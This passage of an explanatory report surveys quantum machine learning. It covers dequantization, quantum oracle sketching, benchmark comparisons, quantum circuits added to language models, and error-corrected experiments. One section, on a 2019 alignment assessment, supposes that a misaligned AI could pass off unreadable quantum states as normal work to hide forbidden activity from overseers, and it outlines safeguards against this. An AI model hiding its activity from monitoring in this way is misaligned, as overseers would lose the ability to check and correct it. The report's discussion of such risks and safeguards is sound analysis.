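Researchers call this dequantization, and they have since applied it to several other quantum algorithms, including one for principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many features by a few numbers. *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (Tang, 2019) attributes the apparent quantum speedups to an unequal comparison, in which the quantum algorithms started from prepared quantum states and the digital algorithms started from raw lists of numbers. Given comparable access to the data, digital algorithms are often only polynomially slower. A polynomial gap can still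 be large, but the quantum algorithm is faster in practice only if that gap exceeds the slowdown factor of quantum hardware.

Dequantization works best when a few patterns explain most of the data, as with tastes in films. HHL also handles sparse matrices that lack this property, and inverting them is as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently. A digital algorithm that matched HHL on all such matrices could be used to factor large numbers quickly, which almost nobody expects. HHL's speedup in solving the equations is therefore probably real, but loading the data and reading out the answer still take time.

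### Circuits that learn

Another approach imitates neural network training. It uses a variational circuit, which contains gates with adjustable angles. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times to estimate a score, and a digital computer adjusts the angles to improve the score. To determine which way to adjust each angle, the digital computer needs the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each angle.

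In many circuits the gradient is far too small to measure. Suppose n qubits start at 0, each is rotated by its own angle θ, and the score is the probability of reading 0 on all of them. The score is then the product of n factors, each equal to cos²(θ/2). For random angles each factor averages one half, so the average score is 1/2^n, or about 10^-15 for 50 qubits. Turning one angle changes the score by a similarly tiny amount, and detecting that change would take about 10^15 runs. At a million runs per second, a single adjustment would take more than 30 years. A region where the score is this flat is called a barren plateau. Many circuits also have many poor solutions where training can get stuck.

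Scoring each qubit separately and averaging the results would remove the plateau in this example, though a digital computer could already solve it easily because no gate connects the qubits. In deep circuits with entangling gates, the plateau usually returns even with the per-qubit score. Designers can avoid it by using shallow circuits or building in symmetries, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argue that these measures tend to confine the relevant part of the calculation to a space small enough for a digital computer to simulate. For example, the gradients of quantum convolutional networks, which are modelled on image-recognition networks, shrink only polynomially as qubits are added, but Tomašev and colleagues report that digital computers can simulate these networks efficiently, given a suitable set of measurements of the data.

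This is a pattern in the known cases, not a theorem about every circuit. Generative models produce new samples resembling their training data. In 2025 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues found a family of them that a quantum computer can train and run efficiently but that are believed to be hard for a digital computer to sample from. Nobody has yet shown that such models describe any data people care about. Quantum kernel methods, in which the quantum computer only measures how similar two data points are, make the training itself easier. But as the number of qubits grows, the similarities can all approach the same value, so it again takes a great many runs to tell them apart.

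### Proposals for training neural networks

A few proposals would use quantum computers to train the kind of neural network that digital computers already train. In 2021, Alexander Zlokapa, Hartmut Neven and Seth Lloyd proposed training very wide and deep networks with a quantum solver for linear equations. If the layers are wide enough, training changes each parameter so little that it amounts to solving one linear system, with one unknown per training example. The number of quantum steps then grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The proposal assumes that the data can be loaded quickly and that a few measurements of the solution are enough. It also applies to a limit in which training hardly changes the network's internal representation of the data, whereas modern language models depend on learning useful representations.

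A proposal called the quantum transformer would use quantum linear algebra to run a language model that has already been trained. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The proposal also needs quantum access to the model's matrices, so the time needed to load a large model's parameters would reduce any speedup.

Tomašev and colleagues make a more general argument for quantum networks. Any digital neural network can be rewritten as a reversible circuit, with a modest increase in memory and operations, and a quantum computer can run that circuit exactly. Designers could then insert quantum gates that at first do nothing and train the enlarged network. If the training went well, the result would be at least as good as the original. The argument is sound for accuracy, but it gives no speedup, because the quantum computer still has to do all the original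 arithmetic, which would take trillions of years for Trinity Large.

Training is also an optimisation problem, so quantum computers would be valuable if they could find good parameters faster. But a large quantum speedup for optimisation in general would contradict widely held conjectures, so a large speedup for training would have to exploit some special structure. Decoded quantum interferometry, a recent method, exploits such structure in a problem of fitting polynomials to data. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the training of large networks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that quantum computers might help with reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The rules of a game can be very short even if playing it well takes a long calculation, so the quantum computer would have little data to load.

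### Sketching the data with a quantum state

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the strongest theoretical result so far for machine learning on ordinary data. The researchers work at Caltech, MIT, Google and Oratomic, which develops neutral-atom computers. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, does not need QRAM. The quantum computer processes each piece of data as it arrives, then discards it, and gradually builds up the effect of a lookup.

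The simplest case is a table that assigns 0 or 1 to each of N possible inputs. A lookup in superposition should reverse the sign of the amplitude of every input whose value is 1, which is a phase shift of 180 degrees. The data arrive as randomly chosen rows of the table. For each row with the value 1, the computer shifts the phase of that input's amplitude by a small angle, 180 × N/M degrees, where M is the total number of rows sampled. Each input comes up about M/N times, so the small shifts add up to about 180 degrees.

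If N is 1,000 and M is a million, each turn is 0.18 degrees and each input appears about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so the final phase is typically off by about 6 degrees. Because these errors are random, their average effect on the result depends on their square, which shrinks in proportion to N/M. Since a turn applied to one input doesn't change the amplitudes of the others, this method needs about N samples to keep the errors small, compared with about N² for earlier methods of this kind.

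An algorithm that makes Q lookups needs about NQ²/ε samples for a total error of ε. The number grows with Q² because each lookup uses fresh data and must be Q times more accurate to keep the total error at ε. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this quadratic growth in general. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026), an October follow-up that accumulates phases the same way, points out that the algorithm can choose when to make its lookups. In the follow-up's setting, requests arrive with the data, so the computer must always have a state ready.

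### The theorem on classification

The main application is sorting items into two classes. Each of N items, such as film reviews, has D features, such as the frequencies of particular words, and a label of +1 or −1. A least-squares support vector machine gives each feature a weight, chosen to minimise

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here X is the table of features, y is the list of labels, w is the list of weights, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. To classify a new review, the computer multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total.

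Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer can do this with about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. No digital machine with memory proportional to D^0.99 can do it with that many samples, even with unlimited computing time. The theorem assumes that each item has few nonzero features, that the equations have a moderate condition number once the penalty is included, that the labels are at least partly predictable from the features, and that the new item is not too close to the boundary between the classes. Similar theorems cover linear equations and principal component analysis.

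The proof depends on how much information a machine can store. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which each useful bit is spread over separate blocks of about N samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so after M samples it has gathered at most about S × M/N useful bits. If the problem requires Q_C useful bits, then M × S must be at least about N × Q_C. A quantum computer needs about N × Q² samples, so a digital machine limited to the same number needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For the problem they use, Q is a small constant and Q_C is nearly N.

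This argument, unlike the one for Shor's algorithm, needs no unproven assumption about what digital computers can't do. But the advantage is in memory, and the running time depends on whether the data stay the same.

| Machine | Fixed data | Data that keep changing while the rule stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Small quantum computer | About N samples and N steps | About N samples |
| Digital computer with too little memory | Cannot succeed with about N samples | Needs more samples than any power of N |
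| Digital computer with enough memory for the data | A similar number of steps, each much faster | Can keep up |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, for fixed data, a digital computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. In a commentary, Hagar describes the result as memory compression rather than a speedup. For changing data, the proven quantum advantage in samples and time holds only over digital machines that are short of memory.

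The theorem also concerns the hardest data that satisfy its conditions. A digital method that worked on all such data would have to solve the constructed problems too, so the theorem rules out any small general-purpose digital method. It does not show that film reviews contain anything as hard, so Zhao and colleagues turned to experiments to address that question.

### Film reviews and blood cells

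The researchers tested the memory advantage on reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells, measured by RNA sequencing. One task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, or one cell type from another. The other was to find the combination of features that varies most across the data. They repeated the tests on newsgroup posts and on chemical compounds that might bind to a blood-clotting protein.

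No quantum computer took part, and the team did not simulate the quantum circuits, which would have been too large. The theory guarantees that the quantum algorithm approaches the exact solution if it has enough samples, so the team calculated that solution digitally and counted the qubits the algorithm would need. For classification the count is

2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the table, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 different words and s as high as 50,000, this gives 56 logical qubits. Doubling the amount of data adds only about three.

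Zhao and colleagues compared the quantum algorithm with two kinds of digital method. Methods that store all the nonzero data needed about a million times as many stored numbers as the quantum algorithm needed qubits. Streaming methods, which discard each item after use, needed about 10,000 times as many to reach the same accuracy. The team also tried two streaming methods that reserve part of their memory for the most informative features. The better one raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at medium memory sizes, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest ones. The team did not test methods designed for film reviews or gene data.

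Despite these large ratios, the amounts of memory involved are small. Ten thousand times 60 is 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes, which any phone can hold. By comparison, 60 logical qubits would take about 60,000 physical qubits at the usual overhead. The tests show that the saving appears on real data, but it has no practical value on data of this size.

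The comparison also leaves out the number of samples. Zhao and colleagues warn that a simple estimate from their theorems gives "impractical sample counts" on real data. In their example, a signal of 10^-4 could require about 10^8 times as many passes through the data as a digital streaming method, which came close to its final accuracy within tens of passes in their tests. Even 10^8 passes through 50,000 reviews would take more than a year and a half at 10 microseconds per review. Zhao and colleagues expect the real requirement to be lower, because a classifier only has to get the sign right, but finding out would require simulating the full circuit.

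### Whether the memory saving matters for AI

Zhao and colleagues present the result as evidence that quantum computers can be broadly useful, beyond codebreaking and simulating materials. Linear equations, classification and data reduction occur throughout science and business, and the quantum algorithm works on any data that meet the conditions. They also argue that memory has become a more serious bottleneck than computing speed, because AI models have grown far faster than the memory of the chips that run them. Some dequantized algorithms may be worth re-examining, since they could still save an exponential amount of memory despite having lost their exponential speedup.

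In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a digital machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a dataset and running time on the same scale. Zhao also thinks the method will probably be useful before codebreaking is, because it needs fewer logical qubits. That comparison omits program length, which matters at least as much as the number of qubits.

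The main difficulty is that the running time grows with the memory saved. A large commercial server with four terabytes of memory can hold a trillion weights. A problem is beyond such a server only if it has more than a trillion features and a dataset too big to store, since otherwise the server could keep the data. The quantum computer then has to read at least about a trillion samples. At 10 microseconds each, one pass takes nearly four months. An algorithm that makes ten lookups needs a hundred times as many samples as one that makes a single lookup.

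Ten microseconds per sample is also optimistic. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) explains that an update affects one entry in the table but may involve every qubit in the register. Picking out one entry among a trillion takes about 39 Toffoli gates, or roughly a millisecond at the rate assumed in Gidney's factoring design. At that speed, one pass would take about 30 years. Zhao and colleagues hope to shorten this by doing many updates in parallel, which may be possible because the order of the updates mostly doesn't matter. But parallel updates need more qubits, which reduces the saving.

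Markidis adds that the quantum state has to last for the whole stream, and that new data must be able to change a computation while it is running. Today's quantum cloud services mostly accept complete programs as jobs. Markidis therefore built a version that first gathers the samples on a digital computer and compiles them into a circuit, and tested it on DNA sequence matching. The matching needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current machines. Preparing the data in advance also loses the guaranteed memory advantage, because the digital computer has to store the circuit.

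The most natural use would be processing a data stream too large to store. Zhao's example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data per hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But even one petabyte per hour is 2.8 megabytes every 10 microseconds, far more than a small quantum computer could take in during one step. Detectors would still have to discard most of the data, or digital computers would have to condense it first. A slower stream would be easier to keep up with, but it would also be easier to store, so there would be less reason to use a quantum computer.

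The result has little direct relevance to large language models. It covers models that add up weighted features, whereas a deep network passes data through many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and no comparable theorem exists for training one. AI companies can also store their training data easily, since ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. They are short of fast memory close to the processor for parameters and intermediate results, and quantum oracle sketching offers no way to train a network without keeping these in memory. Zhao concedes that the results do not imply "immediate utility" for large language models, but compares the present state of quantum machine learning to the period before deep learning, when researchers relied on simple models with good theory because they lacked the computing power to experiment.

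Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the April paper, are more cautious about the technique. They note that its running time must still grow with the amount of data, which may remain a barrier without much faster loading. They do suggest one use with language models, which can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. A module with fewer than 300 logical qubits could in principle keep a record of everything that ever passed through the model. It could answer only certain kinds of question about that record, and only a limited number of times, because reading 300 qubits can never yield more than 300 bits.

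## Experiments with machine learning on quantum hardware

The theorems concern machines that nobody has built. Researchers have tested quantum learning methods on small problems, using today's quantum processors or digital simulations of a perfect quantum computer. Given the same data and tuning, ordinary methods usually match or beat the quantum ones. The strongest result in favour of quantum hardware comes from a task that used data generated by a quantum circuit.

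### Quantum classifiers against ordinary ones

By the end of 2023, published papers made quantum machine learning look very successful. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) found 55 relevant papers that used the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported that it did not.

Selective publication could produce such a record even if quantum models were worse. Suppose ordinary models score 0.65 on average, while quantum models average 0.55 but vary more. If each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum designs and publishes only the best one, the published quantum models will average 0.74.

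Bowles and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison. From 3,500 papers, they kept the frequently cited ones that proposed a suitable classifier, then selected from these at random to get 12 quantum models. These included variational circuits, quantum kernels, and models based on the convolutional networks used for images. They compared them with a plain neural network, a support vector machine and a convolutional network, all standard versions rather than the best available. They tuned all the models and tested them on 160 small datasets, most of them artificial. They simulated the quantum circuits, which had up to 18 qubits, without noise.

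The ordinary model had the best average rank in all three families, but in three of seven groups of datasets the plain neural network came second to a hybrid that places a quantum circuit between ordinary layers. However, the hybrid did just as well on a set of handwritten digits after the team removed its entangling gates. Without entanglement, a digital computer can simulate each qubit separately, however many there are. Two other quantum models did get worse without entanglement, though the team could not tell whether this was due to losing something specifically quantum or just some useful flexibility.

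The quantum models did not catch up on harder problems. Nearly all of them also did badly on what should have been the easiest task, separating two groups of points with a flat boundary. Bowles and colleagues suspect that many of these circuits fit flat boundaries poorly because the circuits produce periodic functions of the data. All three researchers worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

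Later comparisons support the same conclusion. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pairs of models, including some that learn by trial and error. The quantum versions did not outperform the ordinary ones in overall prediction, stability or training time, although they showed some promise in filtering noise and limiting false positives. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) compared quantum and ordinary classifiers on six clinical datasets, giving both identical inputs and tuning budgets. The quantum classifiers came close to the ordinary ones but did not outperform them. In *Tailor Made Embeddings for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a quantum classifier reached 98.5% accuracy and a small neural network reached 99.7% on the same encoded inputs, so the quantum classifier made five times as many mistakes.

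Claims of an advantage remain hard to compare. According to the survey *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026), some studies compare a hybrid model with an unrelated ordinary model, while others compare it with a version of itself in which only the quantum part is replaced. Studies also measure success differently, for example by accuracy, training time or number of parameters.

### A task built to suit quantum hardware

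Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, looked for data on which a quantum model should outperform a classical one. A model is trained on pairs of input and output bit strings and must then produce new outputs with the right probabilities. The team, mostly at Google, generated the data with a quantum circuit whose settings they chose in advance. The quantum model is a circuit of the same form, so it only has to learn the settings.

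The circuit is hardest to simulate when the input is all zeros, and becomes easier to simulate as the input contains more ones. The training data include a range of inputs, so a digital computer can work out the settings efficiently. The quantum processor is needed only afterwards, to generate new samples.

Huang and colleagues ran the model on up to 68 qubits. They gave the same data to transformers and decision trees, which handled small versions of the task but fell behind on larger ones. The comparison favored the quantum model, because it began with the right kind of circuit while the transformers had to learn the pattern from scratch. A digital program that knew the circuit's form could learn the same settings. It might also be able to generate the samples, because the team does not expect the version they ran to be too hard for digital computers.

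To support their claim of an advantage over classical computers, the researchers used an earlier random-circuit sampling experiment on 67 qubits and showed mathematically that their model could represent its circuits. They estimate that about a million training samples would be enough to learn such a circuit, and that the quantum processor would then produce better samples than the supercomputer Frontier could in 18,000 years. The claim therefore rests on the same evidence as random-circuit sampling, and the samples are no more useful than those from that experiment.

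In a second experiment, closer to a practical task, the team used 40 qubits to learn a short quantum circuit that reproduces the evolution of a physical system, even over very long times. Such a circuit existed because the researchers had built a simple hidden structure into the system. They proved that digital computers cannot find such circuits efficiently in general, unless digital computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. The method could shorten quantum simulations, but it wouldn't help train ordinary AI models.

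### Quantum circuits inside language models

Multiverse Computing has run two bold experiments with language models. In May 2026, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues reported in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* that quantum circuits had improved Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model with 8 billion parameters, lowering its perplexity by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones.

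The quantum part consists of 1,024 separate two-qubit circuits, inserted at one point in the model. Each circuit multiplies four numbers by a four-by-four matrix. The team trained the matrices on digital computers and calculated the perplexity digitally, because the full test would have taken too long on quantum hardware. The team then used an IBM processor to answer individual questions.

One question and answer took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. At IBM's list prices, that would cost roughly $13,000 to $25,000 if IBM billed for the whole time. A digital computer can do the same step with about 16,000 multiplications per token, which take an AI chip far less than a microsecond. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that digital computers can simulate the circuits, and they do not claim a computational advantage.

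The improvement in perplexity therefore doesn't depend on quantum hardware. Including the processor's noise in the simulation made the score slightly worse, at 8.759. An ordinary matrix without the quantum constraints improved perplexity by 3.3%, but it had about 2,700 times as many parameters. The paper reports no ordinary add-on of the same size for Llama, so it doesn't show that the quantum form uses parameters more efficiently. Some of the gain may also come from extra training, which the original Llama didn't receive. Wikipedia made up 22% of the training text and is also the source of the test text. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

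In November, a team with several of the same members reported a more thorough set of controls in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026). They replaced whole blocks of a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 with a small quantum module. The module has 32 circuits of eight qubits each, with ordinary layers before and after them. About 90% of its 145,281 adjustable parameters are in an ordinary step that combines the measurement results.

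One module replaced eight of the model's 48 blocks, which held 16% of its parameters, and perplexity rose by only 0.9%. But those blocks were among the least important in the model, and the module's ordinary mixing layers did nearly as well without the circuits. The team therefore also replaced a single block that is much more important to the model's performance.

| Replacement for the block | Perplexity |
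|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.67 |
| Block deleted | 11.94 |
| Ordinary mixing layers only | 12.79 |
| Full quantum module | 9.31 |
| Ordinary neural network of similar size | 9.01 |

The quantum module recovered most of the loss, but an ordinary network recovered more. The module did better with entanglement switched off or the circuits left at random settings, although the team tried these variants in only one or two training runs. The circuits seem useful mainly because they give the ordinary layers varied functions to combine, and digital computers can easily supply such functions. Amoussou and colleagues ran some of the circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor to show that the hybrid works, and they claim no quantum advantage.

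### Algorithms on error-corrected qubits

The trials described so far used simulations or unencoded qubits. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) ran two complete algorithms on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, using logical qubits encoded in the Steane code. Most of the team works at JPMorganChase or Quantinuum. *Physical Review X* published the paper on 19 November, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026).

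The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) searches for the best combination of yes-or-no choices. It starts with all combinations in superposition. Each layer shifts the phase of every combination by an amount that depends on how good it is, then mixes the combinations so that interference makes good ones more likely to be measured. On a perfect machine with well-chosen settings, extra layers never make the result worse, but on a real machine they also add errors.

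Longer, more accurate versions of the circuits gave better results on problems with five and six choices, despite the extra gates. The encoded circuits did about as well as unencoded ones up to eight logical qubits but clearly worse at nine.

The largest trial used 12 logical qubits and 97 physical qubits to choose which of 12 assets to include in a portfolio. Both a one-layer and a two-layer circuit beat random guessing, but the two-layer circuit, which had 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, did worse than the one-layer circuit. The problem has only 4,096 possible answers, which a laptop can check almost instantly. The team picked this example from several because its circuits needed few T gates.

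The other algorithm was HHL, the quantum method for solving linear equations. Perlin and colleagues used it on a system with four unknowns. Adding two rounds of error correction improved the result, but adding four could make it worse. In more than 30% of runs, qubits that should have ended at 0 did not, whereas a rough estimate based on individual gate error rates is about 4%.

The likely causes include errors that built up while qubits were idle and errors that spread from one part of the program to the next. Each component was fault-tolerant, but the researchers state that the whole computation was not. To stop errors from spreading, they could correct every logical qubit between gates, which would need many more operations, or use a decoder that considers the whole circuit at once. The runs are a useful test of how the parts work together, but the test problems are far too small to show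 a speedup.

### What a better machine would change

Noise explains some of these failures. It made the second QAOA layer do more harm than good, and it limits the circuits that Aizpurua and colleagues can insert into language models. When they simulated a smaller model with realistic noise, going from two to three qubits per circuit raised perplexity 35-fold. Better hardware would help in both cases.

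Bowles and colleagues simulated circuits without errors, so noise cannot explain their results. A perfect quantum computer running the same models on the same data would get essentially the same scores. It could do better only with larger circuits, different algorithms or different data.

Small trials provide little evidence about those possibilities. An 18-qubit state has 262,144 amplitudes, which a digital computer can easily store, so a trial of that size can show whether a quantum model suits the data but not whether it saves much time or memory. Bowles and colleagues add that results on small datasets are a poor guide to results on large ones, as deep learning has shown. Trials of variational circuits also don't test methods such as quantum oracle sketching, which needs programs too long for any existing machine. The poor results so far therefore don't rule out useful machine learning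 on fault-tolerant computers, but the case for it has to come from theory.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend shifting from benchmarks borrowed from ordinary machine learning to quantum data. These are quantum states from a physical system that reach the computer before anyone measures them, so there is no ordinary dataset to load. Theorists have proved that for some tasks on such data, quantum computers have an exponential advantage that no amount of digital computing can overcome, although many of these tasks are artificial. The proofs do not apply to the text used to train language models, because it is ordinary data.

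## Indirect links between quantum computing and AI

Quantum computers could help AI without training a model, by producing data for digital models to learn from, helping engineers find better materials for chips, or processing quantum states that a digital computer cannot take in. Each route has at least one step that nobody has demonstrated, and none would directly speed up the training of large language models. AI's help for quantum computing is further along, and has already lowered error rates on real processors and shortened an important quantum program.

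### Simulation data for digital models

Chemists often use machine learning to avoid repeating long calculations. They calculate the energies of many arrangements of atoms, then train a model called a machine-learned interatomic potential to predict the energies of new arrangements with far less computation. The model inherits the errors in its training data, which tend to be worst where electrons are strongly correlated, as in FeMoco. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing lab, argue that accurate calculations from quantum computers would therefore be valuable training data. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that such data will be the first practical contribution of quantum computers to AI.

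Theorists have shown that a simple digital model trained on enough such data can predict some properties of quantum systems that look exponentially hard for a digital computer to calculate from scratch. Factoring probably stays hard even with training data. Random measurements on repeated copies of a quantum state give a short record, called a classical shadow, from which a digital computer can estimate many properties without the exponentially many measurements needed to reconstruct the whole state. But training data can also come from a laboratory, so a quantum computer is useful here only for systems that are hard to measure as well as hard to calculate.

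The main problem is how few energies a quantum computer could calculate. On the machine that Koh and colleagues assumed, calculating one energy for FeMoco would take 33 hours. A thousand would take nearly four years and cost about $231 million at $7,000 an hour. Calculations for smaller molecules would be much quicker, but those are cheaper to do on a digital computer.

One way around this is to use very few quantum results. *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) starts from a universal potential, a general model that covers many kinds of material, and refines it with a small amount of more accurate data. The researchers report success in three chemical applications. Their data come from QSCI, a method in which a quantum computer proposes determinants and a digital computer finds the best combination of them.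 SHCI and TrimCI do much the same without a quantum computer. The quantum data are therefore worth paying for only if the quantum computer picks better determinants than these methods do, and evidence that it does is still lacking.

The case is stronger for processes that unfold over time. Spiropulu and Neven's best example is a hot, dense plasma slowing down the alpha particles in a fusion reactor. Experiments under these conditions last nanoseconds at most, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. They also hope to extend the Quantum Echoes work on small molecules to proteins attached to a membrane or a drug, for which structural data are scarce. A quantum computer would help interpret magnetic resonance measurements, and the resulting structures would become training data for programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins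 fold.

Digital methods are still competitive for some processes of this kind. An IBM processor took 166 seconds to simulate how electrons on a one-dimensional chain respond to a sudden change, and the experimenters proposed this as a practical quantum advantage. *Fast classical simulation of `Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) reports a faster digital simulation, in which one method took 12 seconds per measured quantity on a single GPU. The digital simulation could also reach later times than the experiment did. However, chains are the easiest case for tensor networks. *QSim-Arena* (2026) cites two-dimensional experiments on 56 ions and 72 superconducting qubits that are reportedly beyond exact digital simulation, though good approximations may still be possible.

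Tomašev and colleagues think that producing reliable data on a wide range of problems will require early fault-tolerant quantum computers, and that these may be only a few years away. Even then, the immediate result would be better models of molecules and materials. A language model could use a quantum computer as a tool, much as it uses a calculator now, but this would not make the language model cheaper to train.

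### Better materials for chips

Quantum simulation might also speed up AI by improving digital hardware. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) raised this possibility as an open question in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, and it is still open.

For quantum computing to improve AI chips through new materials, a quantum computer would first have to predict a useful property that digital methods get wrong. Chemists would then have to make the material, engineers would have to fit it into a manufacturing process, and AI companies would have to buy the chips. The quantum computer would speed up only the prediction. A chip material also has to form clean, thin layers, withstand heat and work alongside other materials, and calculating the energy of an ideal crystal does not show whether it can. The electrons in silicon and the usual wiring metals are not strongly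 correlated, so digital methods already describe these materials fairly well. Spiropulu and Neven mention high-temperature superconductors and other designer materials but do not name a candidate for AI chips.

None of this would start until a suitable quantum computer existed, so it probably wouldn't affect AI chips until late in the next decade, if at all. The gain would also have to be large to stand out. Computing power per dollar has recently grown by 49% per year, so a material that doubled it would be worth about 21 months of ordinary progress.

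### Learning directly from quantum states

The strongest proofs of quantum advantage in learning concern quantum data, meaning quantum states that have not been measured. The advantage comes from holding two copies of a state and measuring them together.

Suppose a physicist wants to learn about an unknown state of n qubits. A Pauli measurement checks each qubit in one of three ways, or leaves it alone, and multiplies the results, so there are 4^n possible measurements. Many of them are incompatible, which means that making one disturbs the result of the other. Mathematically, two incompatible measurements P and Q change sign when their order is reversed:

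PQ = −QP

If the physicist instead applies P and then Q to both copies, reversing the order produces two minus signs, which cancel. The paired measurements are therefore all compatible, and the quantum computer can make them together. Their averages give the square of each Pauli measurement's value.

The number of copies needed this way grows only in proportion to n. Measuring the copies one at a time requires a number that grows like 2^n in the worst case. For 50 qubits, that is about 10^15 copies, which would take more than 30 years to measure at a million copies per second. More digital computing doesn't help, because the missing information never reached the computer. In principal component analysis, the quantum advantage depends heavily on the source of the data. Digital algorithms have removed much of the supposed quantum speedup on ordinary data, but Tomašev and colleagues note that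 the exponential advantage on quantum data is proven.

Spiropulu and Neven describe a 2022 experiment in which Google and several universities demonstrated an advantage of this kind on a noisy processor. The quantum state in that experiment was already on the processor. Learning about the outside world would require a sensor that captures a state of many qubits and a transducer that transfers it to the computer without destroying it. Most quantum sensors today rely on single particles or collections of independent ones, and transferring states between different kinds of hardware is still difficult. Possible uses include searches for dark matter and detectors at future particle colliders.

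The digital alternative is to measure each copy as it arrives and store the results. This works well for many questions, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that it is unclear which current problems would benefit from the exponential advantage. If such problems are found, physicists and chemists will benefit first.

### The case for "Quantum AI"

Spiropulu and Neven also expect the most advanced AI to eventually use the richest set of operations that physics allows, because the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old, in the 2050s.

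The first part of this is hard to dispute, since an AI system with access to a quantum computer can do everything it could do without one. But the argument doesn't show that the extra operations are worth their price for most of what AI systems do. Tomašev and colleagues, who also work at Google, expect that quantum computers will never do better than digital ones on some tasks, and that people will keep using mostly digital hardware for economic reasons.

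Spiropulu and Neven do estimate the computation needed for training. For n training examples, a network with about n parameters and t passes through the data, they estimate t × n² steps on a digital computer and n + t × log n on a quantum computer. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the digital computer would need 10^25 steps and the quantum computer about 10^12. The comparison depends on the training proposal and the QRAM discussed earlier, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a fast, fault-tolerant QRAM at a reasonable cost.

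They also suggest that quantum links could relieve bottlenecks between data centres that train a model together. For some tasks, sending qubits takes exponentially less communication than sending bits. However, a receiver who reads n qubits gets only about n bits, so the saving applies when the receiver needs a short answer. Data centres that train a model together usually need each other's full parameter updates instead.

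Tomašev and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which AI improves quantum computers, and these produce better data for improving AI. They acknowledge that quantum computing faces the "existential risk of so few concrete applications". The few they list are codebreaking, quantum simulation, and the polynomial-fitting problem solved by decoded quantum interferometry. They suggest that AI systems with a broad knowledge of science could search for more problems that suit known quantum algorithms. So far, only the first step of the cycle, using AI to improve quantum computers, has produced measured gains.

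### The 2019 assessment for AI alignment

AI alignment is research into making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2019, Sevilla and Moreno concluded that alignment researchers mostly did not need to understand quantum computing. They treated a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator", which might make slow algorithms practical but would not supply new ideas. Alignment research at the time lacked precise statements of its main problems, so they didn't expect faster computing to help much. They also expected quantum computing to give AI research in general more computing power but no new insight.

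Sevilla and Moreno made a partial exception for monitoring. An overseer can't read the state of a quantum computer during a run without disturbing it, and a misaligned system could pass off the unreadable state as a normal part of its work. They sketched a possible safeguard, an extra qubit that flips in any branch of the superposition where the program does something forbidden. They also considered giving a quantum computer to the overseer but not to the AI system, so that the overseer could run checks beyond the system's abilities.

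Sevilla and Moreno's main conclusion has held up well. Leading AI models still run on digital chips, where an overseer can copy every number, so unreadable quantum states are not yet a practical problem. But their view of quantum computers as accelerators now looks too narrow, because the later results on quantum data and quantum oracle sketching concern samples and memory, and extra digital running time cannot make up for a shortage of either. The exponential gains in machine learning that they mentioned, with caveats, now look less promising because of dequantization and the difficulty of loading data. They also asked how progress in each field would affect the other. So far, AI has helped quantum computing much more than quantum computing has helped AI.

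### AI for decoding and control

AlphaQubit, Google's neural-network decoder, learns to infer errors from the checks by training on simulated errors and then on the processor's own data. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the error rate of Google's surface code fell by a factor of 2.18 per step in distance with AlphaQubit, compared with 2.04 for a good conventional decoder. The uncertainty in the first figure is 0.09, so the size of the gain is not well established. If both factors held for larger codes, reducing the error rate from 10^-3 at distance 7 to 10^-12 would take roughly 15% fewer physical qubits with AlphaQubit.

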